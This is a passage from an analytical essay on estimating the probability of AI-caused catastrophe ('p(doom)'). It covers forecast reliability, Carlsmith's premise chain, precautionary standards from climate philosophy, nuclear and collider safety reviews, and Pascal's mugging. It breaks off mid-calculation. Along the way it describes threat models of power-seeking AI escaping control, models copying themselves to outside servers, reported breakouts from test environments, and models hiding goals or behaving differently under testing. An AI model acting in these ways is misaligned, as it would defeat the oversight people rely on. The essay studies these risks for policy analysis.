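A company head who says that AI will be far more capable in two years should be taken more seriously than many people would have taken them in 2024. But p(doom) also depends on whether very capable AI would escape control and whether people could recover if it did, and being right about AI progress does not make someone reliable on those questions.

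Even a long record on a wide range of questions would not reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability, while the other does the same except that it never goes below 1%, so it overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

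This matters a great deal if the dispute is between 1% and one in a million, which is roughly where LeCun and a moderately worried researcher disagree. It matters less between 5% and 50%, because a habit of exaggerating would show up in a forecaster's other forecasts.

### How far the figure moves

The 2026 panel's estimates show how much a p(doom) figure can depend on its assumptions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts also estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe in two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant, and a fast one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median for 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the fast one. For 2030 it was 0.08% and 1%, a twelvefold difference. The panellists' reasons varied, and some expected smaller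 disasters to frighten governments into action before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

Anyone using the panel's overall 5% should therefore consider how fast they expect AI to develop. Someone who thinks the fast-development scenario is nearly here should start from 10%.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the assumptions behind his own estimate unusually easy to inspect. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) he divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He estimated the probability of each on the supposition that all the earlier ones were true:

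1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
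5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost almost all its power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The probability of the whole chain is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

A reader who finds every premise very likely, and gives each 0.9, gets a very different answer:

0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

Assigning 80% to every premise gives a result of 26%, and assigning 50% gives 1.6%. Few people could explain why they were 90% sure of a premise about the year 2070 rather than 80%, yet using 90% instead of 80% for every premise doubles the final figure. Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022. Doubling the probability of premise 3 alone, from 40% to 80%, would have been enough to raise it that far.

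A list of premises with a probability for each is still better than a bare 5%. Two people who disagree can go through the list, find that they differ only on, say, premise 5, and argue about that. But multiplying the probabilities together obscures several things.

The suppositions are hard to keep in mind. For Premise 5, the reader has to estimate how likely humanity is to lose its power in a world where control has already proved difficult and AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. If people in that world are already losing, the right figure might be 70%, which gives a total of about 9%. If the damage has alarmed every government on earth, it might be 20%, which gives about 2.6%. A reader who forgets the supposition and starts from today's conditions will get a different figure.

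The number of premises also matters, because almost any event can be made to look improbable by describing it as a long enough chain of steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%. The product also covers only one route to disaster, so Carlsmith's 5% is not an estimate of every way AI could cause one. If people could also destroy themselves by using AI to make weapons, that probability has to be added, minus any overlap.

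Finally, single numbers hide how unsure the person is about each of them. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, allowed the probabilities of the steps to vary over several orders of magnitude. The result was a best estimate of 1.6%, with better than even odds that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Bates concludes that averages mislead. They can, but so can the alternative. Suppose someone is 60% confident that the true risk is 1% and 40% confident that it is 20%. They can honestly say that the risk is probably tiny. Their overall probability of catastrophe is nevertheless

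0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.086, or 8.6%.

If decision-makers have to decide before learning which world they are in, 8.6% is the figure to use in an expected-value calculation. The spread shows how much they would gain by finding out first.

### Whether governments should use these figures at all

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, think no p(doom) passes these checks well enough to guide public policy. They see three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar cases, but extinction through AI has no suitable *reference class*, or set of comparable past events. People have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither can show whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

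Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact, although they have never seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. No comparable theory connects today's AI incidents with human extinction. Forecasters have only their own judgement, which the two authors describe as feelings dressed up as numbers.

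They also suspect that the numbers are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. Logarithmic scoring also pushes estimates up, because the penalty is unlimited for giving zero to something that happens but tiny for giving 1% to something that doesn't. Todd's findings complicate the point about selection, because the insiders whose enthusiasm looked like bias were the more accurate group on how quickly AI would improve, though this doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

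The political argument is stronger than the argument about bias. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and a forecaster's feeling that the probability of catastrophe is 10% does not provide one. If a ministry stops companies from publishing their AI models, it burdens those companies, and they may reasonably ask what the 10% is based on.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that even an accurate figure would help much. He retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the planners had not asked whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a minister who learned that the true p(doom) was 7% would still not know whether to worry about engineered viruses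 or runaway software, or what to do about either. Harford accepts that people need to discuss how to prevent AI from killing everyone, but he doubts that exchanging numbers is a good way to begin.

Defenders of p(doom) reply that governments are guessing anyway. AI Impacts argues that a decision to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is a bet on the size of the benefits and harms, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever is in charge. A government that rejects a precaution because it costs too much is acting as if the danger were below some level, whether or not anyone has calculated that level.

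A government that weighs expected costs and benefits has to assume some probability of catastrophe, but a person who follows Jonas's rule or maximin can act without assuming any particular probability, once they have judged which possibilities are serious.

Another reply is that people who refuse to give a number still make a judgement about the risk, but hide it. "A meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 40%, so nobody who uses the phrase can be shown to be wrong. Hickman (2024), replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that explicit probabilities make it possible to see who keeps getting AI progress right. This works for the many smaller events that come before any catastrophe, but not for the catastrophe itself. Commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objects that if forecasts are as unreliable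 as they claim, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either.

The most practical reply is that a rough range may settle a question even when no single number can. Imagine a safety requirement that would delay new medicines and cost a million lives, but would remove a tenth of whatever risk of extinction exists. Counting only people alive now, it saves more lives than it costs if

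p(doom) × 0.1 × 8.3 billion > 1 million,

which is true whenever p(doom) is above about 0.12%. Someone at 1% and someone at 50% can stop arguing, because both should support the requirement. Someone who shares LeCun's view should oppose it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes a similar approach on a larger scale, asking how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth.

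Richard Chappell argues in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026) that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology we can't be confident of surviving is enough to justify urgent research and investment in precautions. Deciding on measures as cheap as research therefore doesn't require settling whether the figure is 5% or 20%.

The defenders do not always mention that the "tenth" in this example is as much a guess as the p(doom). If the requirement would remove only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the threshold rises above 100% and the requirement is never worth it. So a range for p(doom) rules options out only when there is also some reason to believe that the precaution would work. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the published figures cannot support a finely balanced calculation about an expensive measure, but they go too far in calling the figures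 useless for policy, since many decisions are not finely balanced. AI Impacts itself describes its results as rough estimates and thinks that urgent, more careful study is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

Gowers is now roughly in that position. In October 2026 he wrote that he was "far too uncertain" to persuade anybody of a particular view of the risk. Until recently, climate change had worried him more. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he mainly argued that an AI would need wants of its own to want to kill us, and that it was not clear that it had any. He now thinks that most of his earlier objections were ones that come to mind immediately and have well-known answers. There are also responses to those answers, and he does not claim to have followed the debate to its end. He mentions that some circles would not find a 30% chance of extinction within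 five years an extreme view, but he does not adopt it. He hopes to nudge readers towards taking the problem seriously.

### Replacing personal estimates with models

Engineers who estimate the chance of an accident at a power station multiply probabilities much as Carlsmith does, but they have measured how often valves and pumps fail. Several groups have tried to give p(doom) a firmer basis of this sort.

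An obvious idea is to start from the harm that AI already does and extrapolate. Harford thinks that smaller losses might tell us something about larger ones. The blogger titotal is more doubtful in titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*|

AI has so far caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Extrapolating from those deaths would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, and the estimate would describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear.

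Analysts have more evidence about narrower dangers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) observes that cyber intrusions are common enough to yield statistics and that analysts can trace the stages of an intrusion. A model of AI-assisted hacking can therefore use measured rates for at least some of its steps, whereas a model of extinction has to rely on opinions for them.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to connect those opinions to observable future events. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions, arranged in simplified networks that show how the answer to one question should change the probability of others. An expert might say, for example, that her p(doom) would double if an AI system were caught copying itself to outside servers before 2030. Unlike an ordinary survey, the method commits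 people in advance to what would change their minds, though it doesn't establish which p(doom) is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the newest attempt, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which the Institute launched in September 2026 and which uses AI models instead of human forecasters. Four leading models search for information and estimate the probability of various disasters, and the Institute publishes the median. At launch, the models estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The human experts' estimates were 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

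The system can repeat its forecasts every week and show how they respond to news. The estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when AI capabilities were assumed to advance faster over the next six months than each model had forecast. The best AI models now match superforecasters on ordinary questions. But these forecasts are still judgements made by software, not calculations from a theory of how AI causes catastrophes. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and because the models draw on what people have published, their estimates may partly repeat human guesses. A government most needs answers to conditional questions, which ask what would happen if it adopted a certain policy. Alexander says AI forecasters did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and the specialists he spoke to thought they still trailed the top superforecasters.

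Lohn proposes keeping the expert judgements without reducing them to one number. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You can be sure of only one star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which he calls *Belief*. Only two sides are certainly not stars, so a star remains possible to the degree 4/6, which he calls *Plausibility*. The gap between the two represents ignorance. Someone who has to give a single probability might say 1/3, based on the three sides they have seen, but a listener couldn't tell from that figure that half the die was hidden.

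The same thing can happen with p(doom). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Lohn gives the two groups' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe as 0.1% and 25%, and shows that the 25% could represent quite different states of knowledge. An expert might have evidence for catastrophe with a weight of 0.25, evidence against it with a weight of 0.75, and no ignorance. Or the weights might be 0.001 and 0.003, with ignorance making up the remaining 0.996. Both cases give a probability of 25% because the ratio of evidence for to evidence against is the same.

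These weights are subjective too, and an analyst who converts someone's p(doom) into them has to guess how much ignorance lay behind the figure. But Lohn's practical advice does not depend on the mathematics. He suggests asking anyone who gives a p(doom) how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. If an expert answers "very weak" to both, the government can't treat the expert's figure as reliable odds and will have to examine the evidence itself.

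## Telling a grounded possibility from idle speculation

When nobody can supply reliable odds of a catastrophe, a government has to judge the evidence directly, and it needs to know roughly how much is enough. Jonas asked for a "sufficiently" evident forecast but did not say how much evidence that required. Most of the later work on this question comes from philosophers who write about climate change, because they face the same difficulty. Physicists understand fairly well why an ice sheet might collapse, but cannot say with much confidence how likely it is.

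### A known mechanism and growing conditions

The political philosopher Henry Shue proposed the most usable standard in "Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities" (2010) and restated it in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015). He argues that people must act promptly, even if they do not know the probability of a disaster, when three conditions all hold. The possible losses must be massive. Their likelihood must pass a threshold, which it does if scientists understand well how the losses would occur and the conditions for them are accumulating. The cost of prevention must not be excessive.

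Shue calls the threshold his "anti-paranoia requirement". It requires both a theory of how the harm would happen and observations that the conditions for it are present or developing, because neither is much use alone. An engineer who knows exactly how a dam would burst has no reason to evacuate the valley while the reservoir is nearly empty. Likewise, the growth of computing power is not a warning until someone explains how more of it could lead to a loss of control.

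Shue's main example is the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, did not consider its collapse likely this century. In 2014 glaciologists reported evidence that part of it had begun a possibly unstoppable retreat. Shue concludes that the collapse will happen, probably over two or three centuries, and that the last opportunity to prevent it passed before most people noticed. He is more certain than his sources, since the title of one describes the collapse only as "potentially under way". But if a process is slow and irreversible, the last chance to prevent it can come decades before anyone can estimate its probability reliably.

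Shue also insists that an unknown probability is not necessarily small. People who dismiss a danger because nobody can quantify it wrongly assume that it is. But it isn't necessarily large either, which is why he needs a threshold.

Shue's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a danger that fails them may still deserve precaution. They don't support a minister who ignores a danger because its mechanism isn't fully understood. His condition about cost applies to the choice of measure rather than the trigger for precaution, because a danger can be well grounded even if every known remedy is ruinous.

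Stephen Gardiner's "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) sets a looser standard. Gardiner defends planning for the worst case, provided that the outcomes considered are in some appropriate sense "realistic". He leaves "appropriate" open, but the requirement still prevents the common error of letting the size of a feared harm make up for a lack of evidence. Some people fear that 5G phone masts will make them seriously ill. Because billions of people are exposed, that reasoning would require taking the masts down despite the lack of any credible evidence. Under Gardiner's requirement, someone must show that the threat is credible before the size of the harm can be a reason not to wait for more proof.

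### Consistency and support

The philosopher Isaac Levi used the phrase "serious possibility" for something weaker than Jonas had in mind. In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), Levi counts a hypothesis as seriously possible for a person if it is consistent with everything that person regards as settled. The person then assigns probabilities to the hypotheses that remain.

A serious possibility in Levi's sense may therefore be a mere possibility that nothing supports. His standard is more useful as a warning to people who want to dismiss a danger. To rule it out, they must be so sure of something that contradicts it that they see no serious possibility of being wrong, and few people are that sure of anything about future AI.

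In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), the philosopher Gregor Betz calls a possibility *verified* if someone has shown that it is consistent with present knowledge, and *falsified* if someone has shown that it is not. Verifying a possibility does not mean showing that the event will happen. Many possibilities that people have thought of are neither verified nor falsified.

Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, uses the term "verificationist fallacy" for treating these unsettled possibilities as impossible. The IPCC's 2001 report, for example, based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on climate models that left out a key mechanism, the melting of the polar ice sheets. The range excluded larger rises because no model had produced them, although nobody had shown they were impossible. The opposite policy, taking everything seriously until someone refutes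 it, has no obvious limit. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, recommends avoiding both by reporting what kind of possibility each scenario is, instead of just calling it possible.

Joel Katzav, a philosopher of science at the University of Queensland, thinks consistency with present knowledge is the wrong test. Betz's definition requires consistency with everything we know, which is very hard to demonstrate for a climate prediction because every model contains simplifications that scientists know to be false. The usual alternative, calling something possible if nobody recognises a conflict with what is known, is much too easy to satisfy. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav imagines a six-year-old who wonders whether the six-year-old next door has hacked his offline Minecraft world while the computer was switched off. The child knows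 too little about hacking to rule it out. Someone who took all such possibilities seriously would have far too many to think about, and most of them could never happen.

In *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2023), Katzav defines an outcome as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it fits what scientists know, at least roughly, about the circumstances and the laws or mechanisms at work in the relevant domain. To establish a possibility, a scientist has to show that something like the actual circumstances and mechanisms could bring it about.

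One of Katzav's examples is a 2016 study of Antarctica by DeConto and Pollard. As the air and sea warm, floating ice shelves may disappear and expose tall ice cliffs, which may then collapse and expose more cliffs behind them. DeConto and Pollard used a simplified but fairly realistic simulation of this to argue that Antarctica could add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100. They did not test the result against everything scientists know about the climate, and Katzav thinks such studies do not need to. By contrast, very crude models in the 1970s and 1980s produced various estimates of how long carbon dioxide would delay the next ice age. Nobody could refute those estimates, but Katzav thinks the models were too crude for the estimates to be taken seriously in practice.

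Katzav puts some ideas that fail his standard in an intermediate category, worth pursuing in research but not yet worth acting on. A government could likewise pay scientists to investigate an ungrounded claim about AI without restricting anyone's work because of it.

So little is known about systems far more capable than people that almost any story about them is consistent with present knowledge. Nobody has even approximate knowledge of how a superintelligence would work, but researchers can study many parts of the usual catastrophe stories, such as how companies train models, what current models do when instructions conflict with a goal, and how easily an intruder can enter a power company's network. A critic could use Katzav's definition to argue that no catastrophe involving a superintelligence can be more than a research topic, but that would ignore the parts that can be studied. It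 makes more sense to examine a claimed catastrophe one part at a time than to accept or reject the whole story.

### Questions to ask about a claimed catastrophe

These standards can be turned into five questions, which are best asked in this order:

1. Can anyone describe, step by step, how the catastrophe would happen?
2. Has each step occurred somewhere, even if they have never all occurred together?
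3. Are the conditions for it growing?
4. What finding would close the possibility, by showing that it cannot happen or is too remote to matter?
5. Has anyone competent tried to close it?

The case against chlorofluorocarbons was strong by these criteria in 1974, eleven years before scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the gases were too stable to break down near the ground and would drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light would split them there and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Laboratory work supported the chemistry, measurements had found the gases throughout the lower atmosphere, and manufacturers were making more every year. Nobody had yet observed the damage or could reliably estimate its probability. The United States banned the gases in most aerosol cans in 1978.

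The mechanism Molina and Rowland proposed for ozone loss was incomplete. They had not foreseen the reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds that caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, where the loss was much faster than anyone expected. A mechanism can be good enough to justify precaution and still lead to wrong predictions about where and when the harm will occur.

A step-by-step account also has a drawback, because vivid details make a story more convincing but less likely to come true exactly as told. Yudkowsky's story about an AI that emails DNA sequences to laboratories illustrates how software could affect the physical world. Better screening at the laboratories would block that route, but not necessarily others. Betz calls it a fallacy to infer that something is impossible because every proposed version of it has failed. Still, the person giving the warning has to offer at least one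 route that survives examination, because the mere thought that there might be others is not evidence.

Asking whether each step has happened shows where an argument is weakest. Until this summer, the idea of AI models breaking out of test environments and into real computer systems could have been called speculation. It has now happened, and those incidents support one step in stories about loss of control. They give much less support to the claim that a model could survive a determined effort to remove it, which needs separate evidence.

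A mechanism may be real but have nothing to set it off, so it matters whether the conditions that could trigger it are growing. For AI, these might include how long systems work without supervision and how much access they have to money, laboratories or weapons. An analyst should use the mechanism to decide what to measure before looking at the trends. Otherwise it is easy to find something that is increasing and call it a warning sign.

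People who warn of a catastrophe should be able to say what would reassure them. If they take a model's bad behaviour as proof that it is dangerous, and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something, no behavioural test can support their claim. They might instead name a method of inspecting a model's internals that would reveal a hidden goal, and say how well it would have to work to reassure them. Some real dangers may be impossible to test for with present methods, but then the case has to rest on evidence for each step that would lead to the catastrophe.

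The last question is whether the possibility has survived serious attempts to refute it or has never been examined. If nobody has looked for a refutation or for evidence of harm, the absence of either means little. Physicists have twice seriously tried to rule out a catastrophe before going ahead.

### The Trinity test

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley to discuss the design of an atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, and so on around the world.

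The fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere rested on a described mechanism, and physicists knew what would rule it out. Such a fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air radiates energy away. Hans Bethe soon concluded that the reaction would not sustain itself, and others kept checking. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico. They made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

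A story later circulated that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Bethe rejected the story. Konopinski and his colleagues compared rates of energy gain and loss without deriving a probability. The comparison gave them a strong reason to think the catastrophe could not happen, which was more useful than a probability would have been.

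The review had weaknesses. The people who checked the danger were working in secret on the weapon, and no outsider could examine their reasoning before the test. The 1946 report, written after the test, ends by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced a similar question about its Large Hadron Collider, which began operating in 2008. Critics feared that its collisions might create stable microscopic black holes that would gradually swallow the Earth. CERN's safety reviewers answered partly from theory. They expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once and found no consistent account of one that would both last and grow dangerously.

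Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe but uses this reasoning as an example of a fallacy, since physicists may not have thought of the theory in which the black holes are dangerous. That criticism is fair for the theoretical argument taken alone, but the reviewers also had an argument that did not depend on listing every theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, some with more energy than the collider can produce. If such collisions destroyed planets or stars, astronomers would see the results.

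The argument from cosmic rays was incomplete because a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at enormous speed and might pass straight through the Earth. The collider's beams meet head-on and could leave something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap. The reviewers therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop very fast black holes of the relevant kind. Astronomers can see many of these stars that are extremely old. Their survival is also better evidence than the Earth's, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it.

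Physicists could argue that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions without destroying the planets and stars they hit. AI developers have no comparable natural record of superintelligent systems. An argument that a new system is safe has to rely on theory, on tests of that system, or on experience with weaker systems that may behave differently.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

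Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. In "Probing the Improbable" (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that this is only the probability if the argument is sound. The theory might be wrong, the model might omit something important, or somebody might have made a mistake in the calculation. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

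P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Here P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% if there is a flaw, then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001.

That is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A more refined calculation that gave one in a trillion would make practically no difference unless it also made a flaw less likely.

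Such flaws do occur. In March 1954 American weapons designers tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. They expected a yield of about six megatons and got fifteen, largely because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Checking the arithmetic could not have revealed the error, because it was in an assumption about physics.

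A second, independent argument greatly reduces the risk from flawed reasoning. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, both fail only once in a million cases. If the risk when both fail is the same 1%, flawed arguments add only a one-in-100-million risk. This is a good reason to value the collider reviewers' astronomical evidence alongside their theory. Two safety arguments for an AI system provide much less protection if both assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

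The formula's result depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument fails, and finding a flaw in that argument does not show that catastrophe is likely. If that probability is only one in a trillion, a possible flaw hardly matters, so the formula does not make every imagined catastrophe a serious danger. Critics of p(doom) may reasonably object that both the 1% and the one in a thousand are guesses. Even without exact figures, though, a decision-maker should ask how often arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong before relying on a very small probability.

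### Is "grounded" a probability threshold in disguise?

Anyone who decides that the evidence for a danger is good enough seems to have decided that the danger is likely enough, without saying how likely. Dominic Roser (2017) makes a similar point about climate policy. People need some evidence to recognise a realistic possibility, and he argues that they can express any such evidence as a probability, however rough. If he is right, a rule based on grounded possibilities already relies on probabilities, and it would be more honest to state them.

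The objection is partly correct, because a test for grounded possibilities should not ignore likelihood altogether. Shue explicitly requires a "minimal level of likelihood", and Jonas accepted that a possibility can be too improbable to be serious. If astronomers calculate that an asteroid will miss the Earth by a million kilometres, there is no reason to evacuate a city, even though they understand the mechanism of an impact as well as before.

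A well-grounded possibility can still be very improbable. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in a hundred million years. The evidence that this can happen is very strong, but the chance of it in any one century is only about one in a million. A probability can also have very little evidence behind it, as in Lohn's example of the half-hidden die. Possibility theory, a mathematical system that grades outcomes from impossible to fully possible, can represent how much evidence supports a probability. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) uses it to distinguish a statistician's 50:50 odds for a coin flipped a hundred times from a pundit's 50:50 odds for a match between two obscure teams that have never met.

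We can also rank evidence without assigning numbers to it. Geologists ranked minerals by seeing which ones scratched which, without measuring how much harder one was than another. Katzav ranks possibilities by how remote they are. He suggests that a three-term American presidency became less remote once Donald Trump had begun a second term, and people can agree with this without agreeing on a percentage. *A possibilistic epistemology of climate modeling* proposes asking first whether an outcome is fully possible and then how remote it is. For AI, a route to catastrophe whose steps have all occurred somewhere is better grounded than an otherwise similar route with a step nobody has observed.

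Such a ranking will have gaps. For example, we may not be able to use it to decide whether a well-understood danger whose conditions are stable is better grounded than a poorly understood one whose conditions are growing quickly. Katzav acknowledges that possibility theory still lacks a formal way to represent remoteness.

Possibilities also combine differently from probabilities. If Π stands for the degree of possibility, the rule for two outcomes is

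Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)).

The degree of possibility that at least one of two outcomes happens is the larger of their degrees, so adding more outcomes of the same degree does not raise it. Forecasters often treat a result as more probable when ten climate models agree on it, even though the models may agree because they share assumptions. For Katzav, if one model is good enough to establish that the result is fully possible, nine more do not make it any more possible. The same caution applies when ten AI researchers agree because they learned the same argument from the same book. But ten independent routes to extinction are more worrying than one, and a drawback of using the larger degree is that it does not reflect this.

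Some researchers try to combine the two systems by treating a degree of possibility as an upper limit on probability. Le Cozannet and colleagues did this in 2017 for sea-level rise by 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. They gave rises above 0.98 metres a degree of possibility of at most 0.34. Katzav objects that if the chance of something may be as high as 34%, a planner should treat it as fully possible. He adds that this approach cannot distinguish an event with a 1% chance from one that nobody has yet shown to be possible.

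Another compromise is to use a range of probabilities. Curry (2019) describes Levi's theory of imprecise probabilities as a middle way between probabilistic and possibilistic prediction, but notes that it needs credible upper and lower bounds, including for the worst case. Decision-makers should use such bounds where they exist. For extinction caused by AI, the upper bound is about as hard to defend as a single probability.

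In *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models* (2023), Corey Dethier argues that the possibilistic approach to climate models lacks sufficient motivation, conflicts with successful scientific practice and cannot correct known biases. Katzav replies that scientists often have no reliable way to tell how a model's errors affect its predictions. In models from around 2010, a major system of Atlantic currents would collapse this century only if researchers added about ten times as much fresh water as, by the best estimates, had caused past collapses. Scientists knew that this shortcoming mattered but could not say how much it distorted the forecasts. Dethier's position is more persuasive where models have a long record of successful predictions, which no model of extinction through AI has.

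The test therefore includes a rough lower limit on likelihood, but people apply it by examining mechanisms and evidence, which gives those who disagree something specific to dispute. For example, if a minister's case for a restriction depends on a model being able to copy itself to outside servers unnoticed, a company can test whether its models can do that. The company can do little to dispute a claim that p(doom) is 10% except reply that its own estimate is lower.

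## Testing the argument for Pascalian reasoning

People who reject warnings about AI often compare them to Pascal's wager, meaning that the warnings rely on an enormous stake to make up for poor odds or missing evidence. The comparison is sometimes fair, but critics use it for three different faults, and an argument can have one without the others. The probability of catastrophe may be minute, the person being urged to act may be able to change that probability only very slightly, or nobody may have any evidence for the probability at all.

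### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century French mathematician, thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, so he asked which belief was the better bet. Believers gain an infinitely happy afterlife if God exists and lose at most some worldly pleasures if he doesn't. Belief therefore has infinite expected value, however unlikely it is that God exists. Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Arguments in favour of theism* (2024) explains that the bettor only needs to know that the probability is above zero. The bettor doesn't need evidence either. The Philosophers' Magazine's *pascals wager* notes that Pascal dismissed the usual arguments for and against God's existence as "futile proofs".

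An infinite reward is a problem for Pascal's wager because it makes every other option infinitely valuable too. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek's example of someone who ignores the wager and goes for a hamburger. That person might still come to believe in God one day, and even a small chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. Going for a hamburger therefore has the same expected value as going to church.

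*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) showed that a finite stake can cause similar trouble. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger again. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but the stranger can make the number of victims far larger still by adding another arrow. On the usual mathematical versions of Occam's razor, which favour hypotheses with short descriptions, this makes the story only slightly less probable, so the number of victims grows much faster than the probability shrinks.

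Yudkowsky worried that an AI programmed to reason this way would neglect the whole Earth because of tiny differences between tiny probabilities. He had no satisfactory solution, but he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back more the next day. Pascal thinks there might be a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting ten times the money. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal replies that the chance is now much lower, because he doubts that the mugger has so much. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and gets Pascal to name a probability that he has them and will keep his word. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Only then does the mugger offer 1,000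 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal's expected gain is

(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days,

and he hands over the wallet.

Pascal's earlier reply was the sensible one. A promise usually becomes less credible as it grows, so he should not have settled on a probability before hearing the offer. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the probability may not keep falling as fast as the promise grows.

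The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose that the probability of extinction is one in a trillion. Counting the roughly 8 billion people alive now, the expected loss is

10<sup>−12</sup> × 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 0.008 lives.

Now suppose that humanity could otherwise have had 10<sup>50</sup> descendants. The expected loss becomes

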